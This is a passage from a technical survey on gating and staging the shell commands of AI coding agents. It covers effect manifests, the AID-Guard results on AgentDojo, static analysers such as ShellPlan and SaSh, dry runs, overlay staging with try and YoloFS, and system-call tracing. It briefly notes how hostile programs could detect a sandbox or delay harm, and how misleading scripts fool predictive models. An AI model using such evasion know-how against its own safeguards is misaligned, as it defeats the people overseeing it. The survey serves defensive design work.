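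Prohibitions are easy to leave out when drafting a policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing formal access rules in one step got 62.5% of the deny rules wrong. A common error was to set the default to "not allowed" without writing the rule that forbids the action. Such a policy is valid code and looks strict, so a reviewer has to check for missing rules as well as reading the existing ones.

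A harness can also test a draft by running it. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a tool that prompts a model for a path policy, adds the libraries and system files the program needs, and makes a harmless call to see whether it still works. This finds missing permissions. To find unnecessary ones, Shi and colleagues remove permissions one at a time and repeat the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes the project's tests, the task did not need that permission. They designed the method to detect hostile instruction files, which takes 44 seconds and costs $0.22 per file on average, but it would also work for trimming a manifest. It depends on good tests, because a permission can look unnecessary when the tests do not cover the work that needs it.

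### The price of exactness

A system that refuses everything stops every attack, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well. Tong and colleagues measured the loss of useful work. They ran two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 Max, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Each model attempted 16 harmless tasks three times, with and without AID-Guard. The researchers used the benchmark's reference solution as the manifest, so an agent could make only the calls in that solution, with exactly the same arguments, and each only once.

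DeepSeek completed 41 of 48 runs without the manifest and 20 with it, a fall of 43.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.8 to 66.7). Qwen fell from 42 to 25, or 35.4 points (14.6 to 58.3). *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security policies, warns that a policy can make a task impossible by forbidding something the task requires. Here, the manifests always allowed a correct solution, but the agents often took a slightly different route. Of the 38 failed runs that had succeeded without AID-Guard, 33 involved a permitted function with different arguments.

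Tong and colleagues then tried a looser, typed manifest. It lets an agent fill a marked placeholder with any text that is not empty, split an approved batch of reads into smaller ones, or ask for fewer results than the approved limit. In one variant the agent could use each entry once, and in the other up to three times. The researchers reran the exact manifest alongside them:

| Harmless runs completed, out of 48 | Exact, one use | Typed, one use | Typed, three uses |
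|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Qwen3 Max | 17 | 18 | 26 |

None of the 864 attack runs in this comparison had an unsafe effect. Most of the gain came with the extra uses, possibly because an agent that splits a batch of reads needs the same entry several times. The sizes of the gains are uncertain. With the exact manifest, each model completed eight fewer runs than in the first experiment, and eight runs is also the whole difference between one use and three. Even with the loosest variant, the models completed well under the 41 and 42 runs they had completed without a manifest.

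The exact manifest helped far more against a fully compromised agent than in ordinary attack runs. In the ordinary runs, it reduced unsafe effects from 1 to 0 in 144 runs for DeepSeek and from 7 to 0 for Qwen. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the model's input, also had no unsafe effects with DeepSeek and kept all 41 completed tasks. When the researchers submitted 44 harmful calls directly, as a fully compromised agent would, AID-Guard blocked them all and admitted 44 matching legitimate calls.

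For coding agents, exact authorisation could block valid work less often than it does in AID-Guard, or more often. AID-Guard compares requests, so it refuses a different call even if the result would be the same. A manifest of effects would accept any command that deletes the right files. But it would not help when the content itself varies, and two correct patches for the same bug usually differ in some lines.

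### Choosing between lists, bounds and questions

An exact list works well for effects that are few, predictable and harmful if wrong. These include deletions outside the build directory, changes to settings and most external effects. For source code that the agent has yet to write, the manifest can list the files, but their contents have to be reviewed once written.

A bound suits files whose names or number change from run to run, such as those in `build/` and `node_modules/`, provided that the user can recreate them. The author should set the bound to the smallest directory that lets the task finish, and state that everything outside it stays unchanged.

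Asking the user at the moment of access works well for rare needs that nobody could foresee, such as a test that turns out to require a credential. In an unattended run, nobody is available to answer, so the harness has to refuse. If the same question keeps coming up, the user should replace it with a rule before approving it becomes a habit.

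## Working out the effects without running the command

To check a command against the permitted effects P in a manifest, the harness needs to know the command's effects, E(c, s). If it can work these out by analysis, nothing has to run before someone approves the command. But no analysis works for every command.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about a program's behaviour in every case. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, as with "Does this program ever delete `notes.txt`?"

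No checker can correctly predict, for every script, whether running it will delete a file. For any program q that only calculates and touches no files, we can write a script that runs q and then deletes `notes.txt`. The script deletes the file only if q finishes, so a perfect checker could also determine whether q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every q (the halting problem). Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle follow a program through every possible state, but there are far too many states for this to help.

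The theorem rules out a checker that accepts every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker is still possible if it gives up one of these properties. It can list every effect a command might have, including some the command will not have, which is called over-approximation. It can accept only commands written in a restricted language whose effects are easy to determine. Or it can answer "unknown" and leave the command to the user or another method.

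### How over-approximation causes false blocks

Let Ê(c) be the set of effects that a checker lists for c. The list is a safe over-approximation if

E(c, s) ⊆ Ê(c)

for every state s in which the command might run. If Ê(c) ⊆ P, then E(c, s) ⊆ P as well, and the harness can safely allow the command. The converse does not hold. When Ê(c) contains an effect outside P, the command may still be harmless, but the gate has to refuse it or ask.

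Suppose a clean-up script contains `rm -r "$OUT"`, and the manifest permits deleting anything under `build/`. In this workspace `OUT` is set to `build`, so the command is permitted. A checker without this value has to list the deletion of any path, and the gate blocks the script. If the checker reads the value first, Ê shrinks to the deletion of `build/` and the gate allows the script. That result holds only while `OUT` keeps the same value. Branches can also cause false blocks, because a checker that cannot determine which side of an `if` will run has to list the effects of both.

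One remedy is to pass doubtful cases to a language model. *CARE* (2026) describes a gate for agents that use the shell. In one example, an agent uses `rsync`, a file-copying program, to copy its `build/` directory to a server. The gate's fixed rules can detect a transfer to another machine but cannot determine whether anyone wanted it, so they produce a warning. A language model then judges the command safe, and the gate allows it. This lets a harmless command run, but the final decision again depends on a model's interpretation of the command's text.

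### Expansion and opaque programs

Shell is harder to analyse than most languages because a shell rewrites a command before running it. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) divides this rewriting, called word expansion, into four stages with seven components. Among other things, the shell replaces variables with their values, `$(...)` with the output of another command, and `*` with the names of matching files. It also splits unquoted results at spaces. In one of the paper's examples, a directory contains the files `a`, `b` and `c`, and the variable `x` holds the text `a b`. `ls $x` lists two files, while `ls "$x"` looks for a single file named `a b` and fails. With `rm` in place of `ls`, the unquoted command would delete `a` and `b`, and the quoted one would delete nothing.

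Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues point out in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* that expansion often requires the current state of the shell and the file system. Their compiler, which speeds up scripts by running parts of them in parallel, therefore analyses each script while it runs. A harness can similarly expand variables and wildcards immediately before execution. This works for `rm *.o` but not for `cd "$(./find-dir)" && rm *`, because the files that `*` matches depend on the output of a program that has not run yet.

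Greenberg and Blatt also wrote Smoosh, a precise definition of the POSIX shell (the standard for Unix shells) that can itself run as a shell. In their tests, it followed the standard more closely than seven existing shells did. Its symbolic mode simulates system calls, so a user can step through a script's expansion without touching real files. The standard leaves some behaviour open (it has 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined"), so an analysis is reliable only for the shell the harness uses.

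Most of a script's work happens in the programs that the shell starts, so even a perfect model of the shell leaves it out. According to *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, a tool can fully analyse the conditions and loops that connect commands, but the commands themselves may be binaries without source code. For these, the tool needs specifications of what each command requires and what it changes.

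### Symbolic analysis of scripts

A tool can use specifications to follow a script without running it. In symbolic execution, the tool represents unknown values with symbols, explores both outcomes of each branch and records the conditions that lead to each result.

The standard example is a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store. The script changes to its own directory with `cd`, prints the directory's name and stores the output in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. If the user starts the script without giving a directory, `cd` fails and the variable stays empty. More than 300 lines later, the script runs `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which then means `rm -rf /*` and deletes everything the user has permission to delete.

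Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, present SaSh, which finds this bug in 4.8 seconds. SaSh analyses the success and failure of `cd` separately, and records that `STEAMROOT` is empty if `cd` fails. It then looks up the specification for `rm`, which lists every path in the arguments as deleted. A constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold together, confirms that the root directory's contents can be among those paths. If the developer adds a test that `STEAMROOT` is not empty, SaSh drops the warning, but ShellCheck, a popular tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text, still warns about the corrected script.

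SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, 97 of them within a second, and did not repeat any of these warnings after the bugs had been fixed. ShellCheck found 42 of the bugs. The researchers chose the kinds of misbehaviour to look for after reviewing these same scripts, so the 70 previously unknown bugs SaSh found in 44 open-source projects are better evidence that it works in general.

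But SaSh is built to find bugs with few false alarms, so it makes optimistic assumptions: it assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, follows most loops only three times, and treats a command without a specification as having no effects. It can therefore miss effects, so a gate can block a script because SaSh gives a warning but cannot approve one just because it gives none. ABash, an earlier analyser, also found real bugs but could not guarantee completeness, which *ShellFuzzer* (2024) attributes to the shell language being highly dynamic.

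SaSh missed only one bug, which was in a Debian script that deleted a directory named by the user. Such deletions are often correct, so SaSh does not warn about them by default. It lacked P, which a manifest would supply.

In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (2025), Lazarek, Jung and colleagues suggest monitoring the script when the analysis is inconclusive and halting it just before it does something forbidden. This defers the decision to run time, when earlier parts of the script have already taken effect.

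### Mining specifications for commands

Experts wrote SaSh's specifications by hand, which is slow because each combination of options can change what a command does. For example, `rm` refuses to delete a directory, but `rm -r` deletes it with everything inside. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates the work by running each command many times in a sandbox in advance.

Caruca uses a language model to convert a command's manual page into a formal list of options and argument types. Ordinary code then uses this list to generate many valid ways to call the command and pairs each with different starting conditions, such as a path that leads to a file, an empty directory or nothing. For `rm` this gives 8,749,056 combinations. Caruca runs every combination, records the system calls and file changes, and derives a specification from the records. Because the language model is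 used only in the first step, its mistakes can lead to missing or invalid tests but not to invented effects.

Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that already had handwritten ones. The exception was `git`, whose behaviour depends on the contents of a `.git` directory, which Caruca's model of the file system cannot represent. Many of the handwritten specifications concern speed, such as whether a command can run in parallel, so not all 59 successes concern effects. The most relevant comparison is with Shseer, a symbolic analyser that looks for harmful file operations in scripts. Caruca matched all 18 of Shseer's handwritten specifications, and Shseer found the bugs in all 12 of its test scripts when using Caruca's versions.

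Lamprou and colleagues also checked how much real use the tests cover by comparing them with 666,468 command invocations from scripts on GitHub. Caruca had run 10% of these invocations in identical form. The figure rises to 97.78% if invocations can differ in the order of options, path names, the values of numbers and strings, or the number of repeated arguments.

The assumption about strings accounts for most of the increase. Without it, and before allowing for repeated arguments, coverage is 18%. The assumption is reasonable for `echo`, which only prints its text, but wrong for `xargs`, which runs the command given in its arguments. If it applies only to commands that use strings for printing or filtering, coverage is about 35%. A gate's designers should therefore not treat 97.78% as the share of commands whose effects are known. Caruca also does not vary environment variables, so it misses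 any effect that depends on them.

Most of the processing happens only once, because a harness can reuse Caruca's results until the command's version changes. With at most two options per call, which covers over 99% of the GitHub invocations, Caruca would finish 103 of 120 commands within an hour each and all but one within a day.

### ShellPlan

A correct analysis is of little use if the shell then interprets the command differently. Li designed ShellPlan, the fast gate mentioned earlier, to remove this second interpretation. One command it handles is `grep -n TODO *.py | sort`, which searches Python files for "TODO" and sorts the matching lines.

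1. ShellPlan parses the command once, accepting only a strict subset of Bash, the most common Linux shell. If the command uses an unsupported feature, ShellPlan refers it to the user.
2. It builds a typed plan, a tree in which each program, argument, variable and output file has its own labelled place. The example has two programs, `grep` and `sort`, joined by a pipe.
3. It checks that the policy permits both programs and compares their arguments with specifications of what each utility may do. A specification lists the acceptable options, and ShellPlan refers anything else to the user. The one for `sort` leaves out the option that writes to a file.
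4. It expands `*.py` using the files now in the directory, and checks the resulting arguments again.
5. It starts `grep` and `sort` directly through `execve`, the system call that runs a program with a given list of arguments. No shell receives the original text.

ShellPlan has specifications for 20 core utilities, including `find` and six read-only Git subcommands. Before running Git, it checks the repository's configuration and refuses settings that could start other programs.

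Li proved a limit on the effects of plans that use only these utilities. ShellPlan starts only the programs in the plan, its own read-only checks and any helpers named in trusted configuration. Running the plan writes only approved output files, temporary files from `sort`, and Git's index, which `git status` and `git diff` may refresh. This limit is a safe over-approximation, but it is narrow enough to be useful.

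The proof assumes that the inherited environment and everything installed outside the workspace can be trusted, and that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested the second assumption on 1,213 options and found no mismatch between ShellPlan and the utility on whether an option takes a value. In 765 test runs, the permitted Git settings started no unexpected program. The guarantee does not cover reads, so an approved `cat` could still print a file of passwords.

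ShellPlan took a median of 0.035 milliseconds to parse and check a command. In a comparison on whole tasks, a remote language model used as a gate added about six seconds, roughly 4,700 times ShellPlan's delay.

ShellPlan wrongly withheld 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.5%) and allowed none of the 316 commands that were not read-only. Capable agents usually found another way when it refused a command. Six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks, and 56 of 60 when Li added tasks designed to require unsupported features. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 tasks with ShellPlan and 33 without a gate.

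ShellPlan did worse on recorded sessions, admitting 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%) in one set and none of 108 in a set from OpenHands, another coding agent. Every OpenHands command began with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support because it changes the directory for the commands that follow. `cd` and `nl`, a line-numbering program missing from the policy, caused 198 of the 221 refusals in the two sets. Most of these false blocks therefore came from gaps that a developer could fill, not from a theoretical limit. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) reports a related gap in another gate, which cannot use a variable set in one statement when it judges the next.

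### Build tools and test runners

For `make clean`, ShellPlan can establish only that the command would start `make` with the argument `clean`. Which files are deleted depends on the Makefile, so the guarantee does not cover `make`. It also does not cover `npm` or the Python test runner `pytest`. A developer can still permit these programs, and ShellPlan marks them as lacking a specification.

Li tested a policy that permitted `pytest` but no writes in the workspace. Of the 398 commands admitted from the recorded sessions, 44 had effects that the policy did not allow, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. None of the 348 commands that used only specified utilities had such effects.

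An analyser could read the Makefile and treat its recipes as a shell script. For workspace A, this would be enough to find the deletion of `src/`. But many recipes start compilers, code generators or Python programs, which the analyser would also have to analyse. A test runner is harder still, because it runs the project's own code, which the agent may have just written. If the manifest limits what this code may do, the analyser usually has to return "unknown".

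### Built-in dry runs

Some programs can preview their own effects. This avoids the problem of opaque commands, because the program that will do the work also produces the preview.

`rsync --dry-run` compares the source with the destination and lists what it would copy or delete. According to its manual, the itemised list should match the one from a subsequent real run, barring system errors and deliberate trickery. For the deployment in the *CARE* example, the list would show the approver exactly which files would change on the server. However, producing it requires logging in to the server, which is already an external effect.

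Git's preview options differ in how much they check. `git clean --dry-run` lists the untracked files it would remove. `git push --dry-run` contacts the server but does not send the changes, so the server may still reject the real push. `git commit --dry-run` shows what the commit would include but stops before the pre-commit hook runs, so in Wang's experiment it would have listed the source file and left out the notes that the hook later added. A harness also needs to know each command's options. The short option `-n` requests a preview in `git clean` and `git push`, but `git commit -n` skips the hook and makes a real commit.

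`make -n` prints the commands that a target would run. In workspace A, this would show the deletion of `src/` and `.git/` before it happened. But the output is a list of shell commands, so someone still has to analyse it. Make executes certain lines even in this mode, so the harness should run the preview in a sandbox.

Infrastructure planning tools come closest to exact-effect authorisation. Terraform, for example, creates and changes cloud servers and databases according to configuration files. `terraform plan` compares these files with Terraform's own records and with the resources that currently exist, then lists what it would create, change or destroy. The user can save the plan and have `terraform apply` carry out those actions without working out new ones. Terraform rejects the saved plan if its own records have changed since, but it may not detect a change made directly through the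 cloud provider. Some values, such as the address of a new server, appear in the plan only as "known after apply".

A preview can differ from the real run even when the tool has no bugs. Files or remote resources can change between the two, creating a check-to-use gap. The preview may also skip steps, as Git does with the hook, so it can't reveal anything that depends on them. Some failures, such as a full disk or a missing permission, appear only when the tool tries to write.

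Most programs have no dry-run mode, but a harness can get a similar preview for many of them by running the command on a staged copy.

### Predictions by a language model

A language model can predict the result of any command, including one with no specification or dry run. ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2024, used GPT-4 to simulate tools such as email and banking services, so researchers could test agents for dangerous behaviour without building the tools or risking real accounts. This was useful for discovering risks, but human reviewers judged that only 68.8% of the failures it found could really have occurred.

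Developers now train models, called world models, specifically to make such predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including the terminal. It predicts what the terminal will show next, using the earlier commands and their output, the new command, and details of the machine such as its operating system, installed packages and free disk space.

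A command's terminal output is a poor guide to its effects. A successful `rm` normally prints nothing, so a perfect prediction of its output would be empty. A permission check needs separate predictions for files, processes and network connections. *MLE-World* (2026) takes a step in this direction for machine-learning experiments, with a model that predicts a structured record alongside the terminal output. The record has a field for the type of error, so a reader does not have to infer from free text whether the program crashed.

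The prediction also depends on how much of the state the model receives. Given only `make clean`, a model would probably predict that the command deletes build products, which is right in workspace B and badly wrong in workspace A. If the harness includes the Makefile, the model can see that the command deletes `src/` in workspace A. But the Makefile may call a script, which may load a library, and the model's answer can look equally complete whether or not it has read them.

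*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that cleans a directory named by `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE`, a variable that GitHub's build service normally sets. The world model predicts a harmless clean-up, as if the variable were set. On the developer's machine it is not set, and the script deletes system programs from `/bin`.

More information about the machine would prevent this mistake, but not others. If several processes race to write to the same place, the result can vary between runs, but the model predicts only one. The model also can't predict the running time of every program, because that would require solving the halting problem. Imgrund and colleagues found that deliberately misleading scripts caused wrong predictions in up to 95% of cases.

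Keeping track of earlier changes can help predict a command's effects. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes Trace2Env, which maintains a reconstructed workspace and notes from past sessions. In one example, a judge scored its prediction 90, compared with 30 for a model prompted directly. That example tested how the terminal displays a long command as someone types it, so it is weak evidence about predicting effects.

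A predicted effect can justify caution, such as asking for confirmation when the model expects a deletion outside `build/`, but it should not justify approval by itself. If a remote service has no preview or test copy, a prediction may be the only information available before the action, and the approver should see it labelled as a guess.

### Choosing a method

The methods work best together. A harness can use ShellPlan for simple commands, a dry run where a tool has a reliable one, and a staged run for most build and test commands.

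| Method | What it covers | How it errs | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted language with specifications (ShellPlan) | Programs started and files written by 20 common utilities | Blocks harmless commands outside its subset; does not limit reads | Under a millisecond per command; developers must write the specifications | Frequent, simple inspection commands |
| Symbolic analysis (SaSh, Shseer) | Many paths through a shell script, including rare failures | Can miss effects, especially of commands without specifications | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes | Reviewing a script before its first run |
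| Mined specifications (Caruca) | File effects of individual commands, for use by other analysers | Misses untested arguments, environment variables and complex state such as Git repositories | From seconds to days per command, once per version | Extending an analyser to more commands |
| Built-in dry run | The changes that one tool plans to make | Can omit hooks, later changes and failures that occur only when writing | One extra run, often with network access | File transfers, Git clean-ups and infrastructure changes |
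| Prediction by a language model | Any command, in principle | Can miss or invent effects, especially when code or state is missing from its input | A model call, often several seconds | An early warning, or a last resort when nothing else can preview the action |

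## Running the command on a staged copy and recording what it does

The most direct way to find out what `make clean` does in a particular workspace is to run it there. Running it on a staged copy protects the user's files, because any deletions happen in the copy. Copying the whole disk before every command would take too long, so many staging systems use an overlay filesystem, which copies only the files that a command changes.

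### How an overlay filesystem works

An overlay filesystem, also known as a union filesystem, combines several directories into one merged view. Linux has a built-in one called OverlayFS. Its lower layer is the real directory, which OverlayFS only reads. Its upper layer is a separate directory that starts empty and receives every change. When a program opens a path in the merged view, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer, then the lower one, and uses the first match.

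Suppose a script changes one line of a project's `config.json`, deletes `old.log` and renames `data.db`, a 1 GB database.

| Operation | What OverlayFS puts in the upper layer | What stays in the real directory |
|---|---|---|
| Change a line in `config.json` | A full copy of the file, with the new line | The old `config.json` |
| Delete `old.log` | A whiteout, a marker meaning that the path no longer exists | `old.log` |
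| Rename `data.db` to `backup.db` | A 1 GB copy named `backup.db`, and a whiteout for `data.db` | `data.db` |

In the merged view, the project now has two files, `config.json` and `backup.db`. A later command run in the same view can open `backup.db` as if the rename had happened. The real directory still has its three original files.

The upper layer also lists the changes, so the harness does not have to compare the whole disk before and after. The harness discards the changes by deleting the upper layer, or commits them by moving the new files into the real directory and deleting every path that has a whiteout.

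### try

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (OSDI 2026), describe `try`, a Linux program that stages any command the user types after it. It needs no administrator rights and no changes to the command. It works in four steps:

1. **Create the view.** `try` makes a temporary upper layer and mounts an overlay on each top-level directory, such as `/home` and `/usr`. It then uses namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own directory tree and process list, to make the merged view the command's root directory. Paths therefore look the same as they do outside.
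2. **Run the command.** Every process that the command starts gets the same view. The user can also turn off the network or hide chosen files.
3. **Inspect the changes.** `try` lists each path that the command added, modified or deleted.
4. **Apply or discard them.** If the user accepts, `try` goes through the upper layer, handling each directory before its contents, and makes the same changes to the real files. If the user refuses, the real files stay as they were.

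For `make clean` in workspace A, the list would include the deletion of `src/` and `.git/`. In workspace B it would include only `build/`.

`try` can also save an upper layer under a name and run a later command on top of it, so a harness can stage several commands before anyone decides whether to apply the changes. The user may apply only some of them, but this can leave the files inconsistent. For example, a new file can't go into a new directory that the user has left out.

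Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads, including data-processing scripts, builds and Git hooks. When they applied the changes, checksums of the whole directory tree matched those from a run without `try`. They also compared it with the built-in dry runs of five commands, and the reported effects were the same for three. For `rename`, `try` listed a deletion and a creation, since an upper layer has no separate entry for a rename. For `rsync`, `try` reported one effect that the dry run omitted, a log file the real command would write.

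Five of the workloads were Git repositories whose pre-commit hooks had unwanted effects, as in Wang's experiment. Unlike `git commit --dry-run`, a staged run executes the hook. The hooks tried to copy `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, into the project's README. The researchers had configured `try` to hide that file, so the copying failed and the Git commits still went through correctly. In Wang's case, a list of changed paths would not reveal the scratch notes, because Git stores a Git commit's contents in compressed files under `.git`. The harness would also have to use Git, inside the staged view, to read the new Git commit's contents.

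`try` is meant to catch mistakes and accidents. Lamprou and colleagues exclude programs that deliberately evade it, so a harness that may run hostile code needs a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine. They report that users often discarded changes because a command had written outside the expected directory or changed more files than expected. In one case, `chmod +x *` had changed the permissions of every file in a directory.

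### The cost of running a command under try

Lamprou and colleagues found that `try` made commands take 1.0 to 8.3 times as long as usual. They also reported slowdowns of 69.8 times for `git clean` and 82.6 times for `patch`, but those figures compare `try` with the command's own dry-run mode, which skips the real work. The five dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average, while `try` took 0.26 seconds to do the work and then discard it. The ratios are large because the dry runs were so fast, and the average delay was about a quarter of a second.

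Most of the time that `try` adds to a short command is fixed. A small program that wrote no files took 165 milliseconds under `try`, including 42 to create the overlays and 37 to create directories. This overhead matters little for a long command. Sorting a file of ten million lines took 1.1 times as long with `try` as without it.

The number of changed files can matter more. A program that created 10,000 tiny files took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to close the staged view afterwards. The delay would therefore be noticeable when an agent installs a JavaScript project with tens of thousands of files, but probably not when it runs a single script.

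### YoloFS and its journal

An upper layer holds only the combined result of everything that has run in it. If an agent runs ten commands and one deletes a file, the layer does not show which command deleted it.

*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a programming tool that uses two stacked overlays to record what each command in a script does. Each command runs in the top overlay. ShellVis then scans that overlay for changes, merges them into the one below and empties the top for the next command. Because it merges the changes, ShellVis can't undo one command separately from the others. Keeping a separate layer for each command would make that possible, but OverlayFS would have more layers to search whenever it looked up a file.

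Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to avoid both this slowdown and the copying of renamed files. YoloFS is a separately installed filesystem that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and covers the user's whole disk. It keeps the contents of changed files in a flat store, where each has a number instead of a path. A separate table in memory, the override tree, maps each changed path to a staged file, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing. A journal records every change in order. For the earlier script, the journal would contain:

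```
stage     config.json as staged file 1
delete    old.log
rename    data.db to backup.db
snapshot  end of command 1
```

YoloFS copies `config.json` into the store when the script opens it for writing, but it copies nothing when the script renames `data.db` to `backup.db`. The override tree maps `backup.db` to the real `data.db` and marks the old name as absent. Renaming a large file therefore takes no longer than renaming a small one, and the user sees the change as a rename when reviewing it.

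By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. The entries between consecutive markers record one command's changes. Each entry also records what the path referred to before, so YoloFS can summarise a command without replaying the whole session. If a later command edits a file that was already staged at the last snapshot, YoloFS writes a new version and keeps the old one.

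To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the override tree from the journal. It keeps the abandoned entries so the user can review what went wrong and the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake. Ordinary file operations use only the current tree, so they do not slow down as snapshots accumulate.

The agent can inspect its changes and return to earlier snapshots, and in some of Zhong and colleagues' tests this was enough for it to undo unexpected damage. It cannot commit changes, because the kernel refuses commit requests from the agent's processes, which it identifies by their root directory, the YoloFS view. The user can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged for later.

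### YoloFS compared with OverlayFS

Zhong and colleagues measured how fast programs could read and write a 1 GB staged file in small pieces. They compared YoloFS and OverlayFS with Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, used directly:

| Operation | Ext4 speed | YoloFS | OverlayFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, data already in memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% |
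| Random read, data already in memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% |

When the data had to come from the disk, both systems were within 2% of Ext4, because the disk itself was the slowest part.

The difference also showed in a more realistic test, based on a series of changes to the Linux kernel. The workflow built the kernel and then, for each change, searched the code, edited it, rebuilt the kernel and made a Git commit. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS, partly because each snapshot required a remount with another layer. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers exceeded a kernel limit.

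OverlayFS was not designed for frequent snapshots, and the researchers had to add processing to imitate YoloFS's features. A harness that commits or discards each command's changes before the next command would need only one upper layer and avoid the limit of 50. YoloFS is most useful when the agent works for a long time before the user reviews anything. Its main practical drawback is that users have to install a kernel filesystem, which currently supports only two Linux versions.

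### Changes that other programs can't see

Gyawali and colleagues point out that programs outside the staged view cannot read staged changes. A web server running from the real project, for example, keeps serving the old code until someone commits the new version. Changes to `/proc` and `/sys`, special directories through which programs adjust the running kernel, do not take effect in an overlay.

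One proposed design, the inverse overlay, changes the real files immediately and keeps the old versions in a separate layer. Other programs can see the changes, and the user can still undo a command much later. Old versions do not slow down file access, so only disk space limits how many the system can keep.

However, an inverse overlay lets an effect happen before anyone has approved it. If a command deletes `src/`, the editor and the web server lose the files until someone restores them, and the server may crash in the meantime. An ordinary overlay is therefore better for deciding in advance. After the commit, an inverse overlay could still protect against a mistaken approval.

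### What system-call tracing adds

Comparing the files before and after a run shows only the net changes. A command that prints a password from `.env` changes no files, so the comparison shows nothing. It also misses any temporary file that a command creates and then deletes.

Tracing fills these gaps by recording the command's system calls. The usual Linux tool is `strace`, which can follow a process and all its children. `try` can run `strace` alongside the overlay. For example, when `grep` searches `one.txt` and `two.txt`, the trace lists the program file, the library it loads, the two text files in the order `grep` opened them, and the output.

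The list of reads shows any access to protected data. The harness can also use it to determine which files to watch after an approval. Under the condition from Spall and colleagues, the approval stays valid as long as those files are unchanged.

Failed lookups belong on that list too. Many programs look for a settings file in several places and use built-in defaults if they find none. If somebody later creates one of the missing files, the program may behave differently even though nothing it read before has changed. `try` records failed lookups for this reason.

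The order of events can also affect the decision. A script that copies a database and then deletes the original leaves the same files as one that renames it, but only the first can fail during the copy.

A trace can also show which process made each change. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines an overlay with `strace` and a program that holds outgoing network requests. It reconstructs the process tree from the system calls that start new processes. For each file change, it records which program made it and which program had started that program. This would help an approver distinguish a test runner deleting its own temporary files from a newly installed package deleting someone else's.

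A trace shows only that a process opened a file, not how it used the contents. If a process reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether assumes that data from the first may have reached the second. This over-approximation is safe but causes some false blocks. A search with `grep -r` over the whole disk opens every file it can, including those with secrets. Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless recorded sessions, 17 of them because of reads of sensitive files, such as those from broad searches.

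The time tracing adds depends on how many system calls it records. `try` records when a program opens a file but not every later read and write. Tracing still adds more time to a Python script than to a small compiled tool, because the script loads many library files at startup. Wu and colleagues measured a median delay of 14 milliseconds per command. Sistla and colleagues found that `strace` slowed their experiments considerably, and suggest replacing it with an in-kernel tracer.

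### One run is one sample

A recording describes one run, and the next run may differ. Suppose an effect occurs in a fraction p of runs, independently each time. The chance that n staged runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an effect occurs in one run out of ten, a single staged run will miss it 90% of the time, and ten staged runs will still miss it 35% of the time. Finding rare effects by repeating the run therefore takes many runs.

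Repeating the staged run is even less useful when a command's effects depend on the time. A script that deletes logs older than 30 days may delete nothing today and a hundred files tomorrow. Two staged runs a minute apart would give the same result but not predict tomorrow's. In this case, reading the script is better than running it on a staged copy, because reading it would reveal the 30-day rule.

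### Programs that behave differently when staged

The staged environment can change what a program does. Inside `try`, a command appears to run as the administrator, so programs such as `npm` may behave differently. The command also cannot switch to another user or work on other users' files. Zhong and colleagues found public reports of sandboxes blocking tests, builds and access to the graphics processor.

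These differences often cause a visible error, but some leave no sign. Wu and colleagues warn that a hostile program could detect the test environment and behave harmlessly there, or delay its harmful effects. Their benchmarks contain no such programs, so their results do not show how well a staged run would handle them.

If a test suite needs a service that the staged copy lacks, such as a database, it stops when it tries to connect, and the recording may look harmless only because it ends there. A script that ignores the failed connection can be worse, because it may continue with an empty value and do things it would never do on the real machine.

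Developers can provide stand-ins for services they know. Sistla and colleagues did this when replaying recorded agent sessions, but had to leave out sessions whose services they could not imitate. No general solution exists for remote services, because nobody can predict how an arbitrary server will reply. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing the script and letting the user type the expected reply, though they have not tested this. At a minimum, the harness should mark a failed or interrupted run as incomplete, which corresponds to EffectMatch's indeterminate class.

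### Gaps in the recording

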